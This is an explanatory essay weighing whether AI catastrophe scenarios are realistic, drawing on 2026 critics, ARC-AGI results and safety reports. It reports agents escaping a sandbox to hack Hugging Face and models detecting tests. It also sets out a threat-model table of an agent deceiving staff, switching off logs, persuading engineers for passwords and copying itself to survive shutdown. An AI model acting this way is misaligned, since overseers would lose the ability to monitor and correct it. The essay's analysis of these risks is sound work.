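# Are AI catastrophe scenarios unrealistic given what AI can do today?

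## What do critics mean by calling AI catastrophe science fiction?

AI catastrophe scenarios describe how artificial intelligence could cause mass deaths or damage on a comparable scale. The most extreme scenarios end in human extinction. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed such scenarios for decades, and for much of that time others in the same field have dismissed them as science fiction. Critics usually argue that the AI systems people use today are too limited to cause anything like the events in the scenarios, so the warnings concern machines that nobody has built.

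### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and helps to build its own successors. He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", a statement reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

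Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

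Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a veteran critic of the AI industry, replied within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers they could stop worrying about extinction by 2030, and said a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" was making AI's real problems worse. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction would happen, Coxon could only point to a recent hacking incident. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, said on Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported the remark and said Coxon's post had 150 million views.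 Two weeks later Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

### What the two sides are arguing about

The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are built around a large language model, which learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. A model that only answers questions in a chat window can do little by itself, but one that works as an agent can carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, it can run a program, look at the result and decide what to try next.

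Much of the disagreement also depends on the difference between capability and propensity. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it to the task with good tools and instructions. Propensity is how readily it uses a capability in ways its developers or users do not want. The hacking incident that Coxon mentioned shows why the distinction matters. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were leaky. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a similar account, which Ball passed on. She said OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route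 to the internet, and its staff could have switched the model off at any time had they been paying attention. These are reasonable points about propensity and about OpenAI's security, but they don't cast doubt on the agents' capability, since nobody disputes that the agents managed the break-in.

There are two main routes by which AI might cause a catastrophe. One is misuse, harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI. The other is loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, draw much the same line, though they put accidents together with misuse, and they observe that the routes assume different things about what AI can do. For misuse they cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took an AI system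 designed to find medicines and had it generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. That system was nowhere near human-level intelligence, and it did not need to be, because people would supply the motive and the rest of the work. (A list of molecules is also a long way from a weapon.)

The loss-of-control route usually assumes a system at least as generally able as a person, and often a superintelligence. In the version Swoboda and colleagues describe, developers fail to specify exactly what they want, so the system ends up with a goal that is slightly or badly wrong. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so it has reason to resist correction. Recursive self-improvement follows, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which speed up the next round, until people can no longer outmanoeuvre them.

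### A short history of the objection

Critics made the same objection when AI could do far less. In early 2015, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were talking about AI wiping out the human race, a reporter asked Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, about the idea. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports his answer, which became the best-known comparison in the debate. Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that overcrowding might be a pressing problem there in hundreds of years, once the planet is colonised, but that nobody can do anything productive about it today.

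In the same interview, Ng made a less often quoted argument about method. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", and his evidence was machine translation. Systems had by then been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. That example is out of date. Even LeCun, a critic of language models, now grants that they are superhuman at translation, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

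Ng repeated his Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he also conceded robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, but said they were not "even close" at the time. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century was roughly one in 10 million.

By then ChatGPT had brought the argument to a much wider public. In March 2023, Marcus signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Two months later, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) noted, he declined to sign a one-line statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. So from early on, a critic could want AI slowed down and still think the talk of extinction was overdone. LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that language models were not as smart as a house cat,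 as TechSpot reported, and he was still making the comparison in 2026.

Mitchell is sceptical for a different reason. In an April 2024 interview with El País, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she called the idea of AI getting out of control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative" because she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. That is a claim about the system's propensities, and its truth does not depend on how capable the system is. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should.

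The label has stuck partly because some of the warnings are told as stories. James Ball (2025) reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *The end is nigh*, and the magazine's summary called the book in part "third-rate sci-fi". But "science fiction" can describe where an idea came from or whether it could happen, and an idea's origin is very little evidence of whether it could happen. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that models that detect when someone is testing them used to be science fiction and are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

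### The argument in three premises

Read as a claim about what could happen, the objection comes to this:

1. An AI-caused catastrophe requires AI systems with certain capabilities.
2. Today's systems lack those capabilities.
3. AI systems will go on lacking them for as long as matters.

From these the critic concludes that the scenarios are unrealistic and that nobody needs to act on them now.

The first two premises together form an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot do what the harm requires. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the system's propensities. If a system cannot keep itself running against its operators' wishes, it doesn't matter whether it would be inclined to. But the argument covers only existing systems, and only the route to catastrophe that the critic had in mind. A critic may be right that no current system could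 escape human control and still be wrong about how much help one could give a person who wants to make a weapon.

Any conclusion about the future depends on the third premise, and on what "for as long as matters" means. A critic answering Coxon has to cover the years to 2030, and one answering Hubinger has to cover ten years. A critic answering someone who wants to begin research on safeguards also has to cover the time the research would take, because a danger fifteen years away is no reason to wait if the safeguards take twenty years to develop. Ng could call such work unproductive in 2015 because he was thinking on a timescale of centuries.

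Critics also make two objections that do not depend on what AI can do. The first is that talk of apocalypse is a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that it draws attention away from data centres and AI in warfare, and Philip Ball makes the same complaint about fraud and deepfakes. The second is that such talk serves the companies' interests. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies hype fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers, and Marcus thinks every warning of doom brings the AI companies more investment. Neither charge, true or false, settles whether the danger is real, and the evidence for them is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk) found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment,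 and thought the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. According to Axios, Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, so he did not stand to gain from a higher share price.

### Not now, not soon, not with this kind of technology

Critics who use the capability argument draw at least three different conclusions from it, which people often confuse. "Not now" means that present systems could not cause a catastrophe. "Not soon" means that no system will be able to for some number of years, a claim that is of little use until the critic says how many. "Not with this kind of technology" means that large language models will never be able to, however large they become. The second and third conclusions each imply the first, but neither implies the other. Another method might produce a system capable of causing a catastrophe in five years even if language models never can, or language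 models might become capable of it in fifty years.

Marcus's position combines "not now" and "not soon". He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He says that superintelligence is "not true yet, though presumably true eventually", so he does not dismiss it as a fantasy. His headline attaches the date 2030 to his reassurance. He also doubts that even a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone, but that argument is about extinction and doesn't depend on the year.

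LeCun's firmest conclusion is that large language models will never lead to superintelligence, which he said in March 2026, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He is much less definite about dates. Asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He accepts that machines could one day match general human intelligence by some other method, so his view gives lasting comfort only if nobody finds that method. It also has little bearing on misuse, for which a system well short of human intelligence might be enough.

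Ng holds a very strong form of the "not soon" view, since his odds of one in 10 million cover a whole century. In 2015 he also argued "not with this kind of technology". Mitchell's position is more modest than those of the critics she appears with in news stories. She told Riley that language models do not "yet" have the internal models of the world that a mind needs to cope with novelty, which is a "not now" claim. She said that people very much disagree about whether scaling up present methods will be enough, and she took no side.

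Philip Ball is hard to classify because he hardly makes the capability argument. In a second essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says the real counter-argument is about framing and has nothing to do with numbers or probabilities. He objects to the industry setting the terms of the debate and to journalists letting it do so.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are well worth debating. He calls it harmful to throw out the whole discussion because no such disaster has happened yet. He also argues that runaway self-improvement won't happen soon. He expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up AI research, but its gaps in intuition and creativity, along with human bottlenecks inside the companies,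 keep the gains well below what insiders expect.

Many of the people issuing the warnings agree that the danger is not here yet. Hubinger said that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, TechSpot reported. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise found that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, comes closest to being an exception. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

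Some systematic evidence suggests that the disagreement lies mostly in the third premise. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and judged that 82% of the pairs reached contradictory conclusions. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about current facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of critics, and the arguments they give on air may not be the reasons they hold their views. One of the pairs compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks it impossible to guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They agree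 about the state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people will be able to recover from the failures.

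## What do critics say today's systems lack?

Critics who say today's systems lack the capabilities for a catastrophe name specific things that are missing, so anyone can check the claim. Some, but not all, of what they named at the start of 2026 had arrived by the end of the year.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun has the most developed account of what is missing. In Paris in July 2026, he said that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In his view, a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In Seoul in October, he said that nobody has built a robot that can carry out a task without any training (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He added that nobody has built a level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that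 can drive anywhere without a person ready to take over, even though a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

He attributes the gap to next-word prediction. He thinks it works for coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, but that most events in the physical world are far harder to predict. He wants to build "world models", systems that learn physical laws and causes and can predict an action's results. Planning requires this ability because a planner has to compare the likely results of several actions before taking one.

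The evidence about the physical world mostly favours Yann LeCun. He and Randall Balestriero added to it on 29 October, reporting that a small model trained on good data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes the study. LeCun has a stake in the result, because his company AMI Labs raised about $1 billion to build such systems. The study compared how good the two models' pictures of the world were, so it doesn't establish that language models have none.

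The evidence on planning goes against him. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of legal actions, and has to find out by experiment which squares belong together as objects, how each action changes them and what counts as winning.

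OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, did this by building small models of each game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down the objects, the rules and the exact order of its next moves in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it run its own code. For a maze full of guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened.

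That is roughly a world model in LeCun's sense, though only of a simple world of coloured squares. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. So it is no longer true in general that language models cannot plan, though the claim still holds for the physical world. This limits what an AI could do without people to act for it or much better robots. It is less reassuring about harm done through computers, because that work consists of handling symbols, which LeCun grants these models are good at.

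### Reliability outside the training data

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well only on cases that resemble their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a small network that learned to copy even numbers written in binary and then failed on odd ones. Every number in its training data ended in 0, so it had never learned what to do with a final 1. Today's models are trained on vastly more data, which makes the weakness harder to find or rule out. When a model gets a question right, it may have learned the rule, or its training data may have included something very similar.

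Mitchell focuses more on what would fix the problem. She thinks language models lack internal models of the world, and she told Riley that dealing with novelty also takes analogy, the ability to apply an abstract idea to a new situation. She is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, but she thinks having one makes learning more efficient.

Unreliability matters most in long tasks, because errors compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, cites research finding that the rate of made-up information in text also rises sharply as answers get longer. But the hundred-step calculation assumes that the system never notices a mistake and has only one attempt. Checking predictions, as Astra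 does, is one way to notice mistakes. And a method that works one time in ten will work at least once in twenty independent tries about 88% of the time, so unreliability protects people much less where failure has few consequences and nobody is watching.

The ARC-AGI tests bear most directly on novelty. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

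Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March, which its creators took as a measure of how far AI was from human adaptability. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that ARC Prize then reviewed 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced the failures to three systematic errors. By September the best score was either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

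| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – | 100% |

The gap comes from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines this as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The adapted harness keeps the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long.

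Memory seems to explain most of the difference. When ARC Prize raised Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum, its score rose from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup but stayed at about 98% on the adapted one.

ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the standard setup, where Astra fell well short. But the adapted score is the relevant one for judging capability, because anyone using a model for serious work would let it keep its memory.

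The same problem had already distorted the July results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. Its score tripled when it was allowed to retain its reasoning and condense its history. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six. The official July score of 7.8% therefore partly reflected how the test was set up, so critics could not treat it as proof that the model was unable to adapt.

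On the adapted setup, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need far more trial and error than a person. To set the baseline, it had about 500 members of the public play the games before the launch and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

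Marcus and Mitchell still have some evidence for their view. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill with one sort of unfamiliar puzzle did not carry over to another. Even the frontier models scored close to zero when the ARC-AGI-3 games came out. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games for anyone to practise on, so a high score in November is probably weaker evidence of coping with real novelty than the same score would have been in March. Nobody knows how the models would do on the next unfamiliar test, but so far they have failed at first and developers have closed the gap within months.

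### Goals of their own

Many critics say that AI systems have no goals, so they have no reason to turn on anyone. LeCun made a version of this argument when he said that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were doing what people had asked of them. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, finds evidence for it in sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them. He sees in this "an excessive deference to human cues" rather than the pursuit of power that the scenarios predict. Mitchell complained to Riley that people describe these systems as devious and scheming, and that politicians believe these descriptions and base policy on them.

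Even if these critics are right that the systems want nothing, a system can still do harm in pursuit of a task, because the task supplies the goal. An agent breaks a difficult task into steps, and some steps are useful for many tasks, such as obtaining a password, getting more computing time or removing a restriction. The agent can take these steps without being told to, and it needs no motive beyond finishing the task. The agents in July were trying to do well on a hacking test, as the computer scientist Cal Newport notes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, and they needed no other motive. The task doesn't have to be spelled out either. Astra worked out what counts as winning in ARC-AGI-3, which players are not told.

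A weaker form of the argument still has some force. An agent that takes its goals from its tasks has no reason to continue after a task ends, or to hide for months waiting for a better opportunity. It also has little use for extra power if the task is small and well defined. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox in the tests where it could run its own code. A lasting loss of control therefore seems to require either a very open-ended task or a goal that training accidentally left in the system and that persists across tasks. Misuse requires neither, because the person misusing the system supplies the goal.

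Some people are reassured for the opposite reason. Technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its continued existence. This argument is incompatible with the one about missing goals, since a system that wants nothing does not value anything. Franzen thinks it much more likely that people will misuse AI by sending it on destructive missions.

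### The limits of scaling

Newport makes the broadest claim, in a September essay responding to Coxon and Hubinger. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that if it is possible, it is "many, many key technical innovations" away. He says scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough". He doesn't say why there, but LeCun's argument would provide a reason. If text leaves out most of what a mind needs to know about the world, more text and bigger models will not supply it.

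Newport seems to be right that scaling alone is not enough, and some of the best evidence comes from researchers who got high scores. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write out the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.33% on the public games and reached 95.35% with their harness, without any change to the model. (They reran the games on which it had done badly and kept the better score, which inflates the figure somewhat.) Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, likewise attributes strong results to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

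But this is not much comfort, because the companies don't rely on scaling alone. If progress needs technical innovations, its pace depends on how fast they arrive, and Newport doesn't list them or say when he expects them. One of his readers commented that frontier models had scored no better than 2% on ARC-AGI-3 early in the year and had "completely solved it" by September. In July, Zeng and colleagues had to tell the models to write down the rules of a game. Two months later, Astra was doing something similar in its own notes.

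It is also unclear what counts as a language model. Astra keeps its reasoning between steps and, with the right tools, writes and tests software. If such a system is still a language model, then language models can do many things that critics had doubted. If the additions make it something else, the critics' claim about language models could still be true, but it no longer describes what the companies are building.

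"General intelligence" is just as hard to define. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra qualifies. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. OpenAI nevertheless declared that the age of artificial general intelligence had begun, based on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web.

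### The missing precursors

Newport dismisses recursive self-improvement as a "trope" that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea, often called an intelligence explosion, in 1965. In a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi says that after sixty years nobody has observed any of the three things the catastrophe scenarios require: sustained recursive self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness", and misalignment that is lethal and impossible to fix.

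The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results don't contradict his claim about self-improvement. He wrote that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers had devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. People also designed the harness that Zeng and colleagues used to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Astra did build its own tools for each game, and sometimes small software libraries, but building tools to play a game is far less than designing a better AI system.

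The two charts El Louadi offers as further evidence are weaker than they look. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of sudden acceleration. He says he drew the line by converting growth in computing power into predicted performance with a standard formula. The formula is smooth, so the line would have been smooth however the models had actually performed.

The other chart shows spending on research rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%. On another test, ARC-AGI-2, the best verified commercial score rose by about 55 points between December 2025 and July 2026. This shows how much the trend depends on the choice of test, though it doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

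His other two precursors are harder to check. He does not say what observation would count as strategic awareness. Coxon's remark that models now routinely detect tests describes one fairly modest ingredient of it. Nobody could observe lethal, unfixable misalignment before the catastrophe was under way, so its absence means only that the catastrophe has not happened. El Louadi says that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, which would be relevant, but he cites no figures.

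The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weaker evidence than El Louadi suggests. For nearly all of that time, no computer could contribute anything to AI research, so even people who believed Good would not have expected an explosion. Only the last few years test the idea, and El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration.

### Which shortcomings remain

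Of the abilities critics say today's systems lack, learning unfamiliar rules and planning with them has improved most, at least in computer-based tasks. The improvement has also spread beyond the richest companies. Frieder's system, which runs a freely available Chinese model offline, scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 using four graphics processors and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 using one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's own competition, where 24% had been enough to win in 2025.

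AI systems also still handle the physical world poorly, do not improve themselves without people, and show weak judgement on open-ended tasks. They are also unreliable, although how much this matters depends on whether a failed attempt has consequences.

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system has goals of its own, is strategically aware, or understands anything. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. She also recalls a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse, Clever Hans, was reading the body language of whoever asked the question. An AI system can likewise pass a test without having the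 ability the test is meant to measure. It can also fail a test despite having the ability, as GPT-5.6 partly did in July. ARC Prize is still exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

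## What would an AI-caused catastrophe require?

The abilities AI lacks count against the catastrophe scenarios only if a catastrophe would require them. The first premise of the critics' argument is that it would, but the abilities required vary enormously with the outcome, since killing everyone is far harder than killing millions, and with how much of the work people would do for the AI.

### Three conditions for losing control

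The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest official account of what loss of control would require. It was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists three conditions: AI systems must have capabilities that would let them undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities in that way, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the access and opportunity to do harm.

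Their table lists seven capabilities. We can see what each would contribute by imagining an AI agent that looks after a company's computers and has somehow acquired a goal the company doesn't want.

| Capability | Meaning | What it would add in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans, using tools, delegating work and getting past obstacles | The agent can work towards its goal for days without instructions |
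| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, its setting and the ways developers can modify it | It can behave well in tests and differently in real use |
| Theory of mind | Inferring people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | It can predict which actions would alarm the staff |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | It can file reports that hide what it has done |
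| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it | It can switch off the activity logs |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to do or believe something | It can talk an engineer into handing over a password |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating and maintaining copies or variants of itself | It can keep running elsewhere after the company shuts it down |

Bengio and colleagues define all seven by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so none of them requires consciousness. They don't present the list as complete, and they note that experts disagree about which combination would be enough. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also listed the abilities to develop better AI systems and to mount cyberattacks. The imaginary agent would have to use several of these abilities together, in the right order, over a long period and against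 people trying to stop it.

A harmful propensity could arise in two ways. Someone could instruct a system to undermine human control out of malice, because they think AI should be freer, or because they have become attached to it. The more common worry is misalignment, where the system ends up with a goal its developers did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. The agent learned to navigate well but learned the wrong goal, so when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

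People mostly control the third condition, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach (the internet, cloud computing, other software) and what it has permission to do. A model has far more opportunities to copy itself when it controls a cloud computing account than when it only answers customers' questions. Companies can keep AI away from power grids and banks, but Bengio and colleagues point out that competition gives them a reason to loosen such limits when the limits slow them down or cost money.

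So for this route the critics' first premise is right. But a critic could also accept that such capabilities are coming and still expect developers to prevent a loss of control, by aligning the systems well or keeping them away from anything critical. That is a prediction about what developers will do, and the weakness of today's AI does not support it.

Bengio and colleagues set aside a slower, passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct their own institutions. This scenario requires much less of the technology, since AI only has to be good enough, or cheap enough, for people to keep handing work to it.

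### What human extinction would take

The requirements are highest for extinction. In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

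They concluded that an AI could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people would be too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Vermeer calls the result "cataclysmic", but expects that some people would survive.

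Pathogens came closer to being able to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only about 8,000, a disease would have to kill 99.9999%. It would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves at the first news of it. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, so the main obstacle to extinction is reaching those communities.

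In passages of the report reproduced in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers write that they could not determine whether the scenario is a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They add that a disease might not need to be so lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed it.

Malicious geoengineering weakened their hypothesis more than any other scenario. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The researchers call this a true extinction threat and were surer of it than of the others, but AI's role in it is the least obvious. They write that "it is unclear how AI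 might be instrumental in causing this effect".

They found that in every scenario, an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

To cause human extinction, an AI would need to be able to operate without people. Data centres depend on electricity, cooling and spare parts, and an AI that killed the people who provide them would probably shut down before it had killed everyone else. Extinction therefore seems to require robots that can run at least a small industrial economy, and today's AI is weakest at dealing with the physical world.

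The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI already in control of society would have much easier methods. It could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group make weapons for some invented reason. Historical genocides show that killing on a large scale takes little technology. The AI also wouldn't have to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it.

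This is a good answer to the point about isolated communities, since a patient AI could deal with them at any time. But it assumes that humans have already lost control, and that step requires most of the abilities in Bengio and colleagues' table. RAND's study is also limited to dangers that people already understand. Vermeer mentions that some of the people most worried about AI expect a superintelligence to use new technology, such as nanotechnology. Nobody can work out how many people would survive a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so the study does little to address their concern.

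### Outcomes short of extinction

Extinction is only one way humanity could lose its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis, distinguishes it from two other permanent outcomes. One is a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never rebuild. The other is permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. People might be numerous and even prosperous, but they would have lost any real influence over where civilisation is heading.

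One proposed framework for assessing AI that acts on its own uses five properties of the system: its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time and strategic competence, meaning how well it anticipates and adapts to opposition. Two other factors are how far the system's behaviour departs from what its developers intended and how weak the safeguards are. These factors are not meant as a checklist, because misuse can succeed with little autonomy and a single action can do lasting damage without persistence.

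They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people never recover from it. If p is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe and Q is the probability of getting through it without any of the three permanent outcomes, then the probability of reaching a permanent outcome by way of a catastrophe is

p × (1 − Q)

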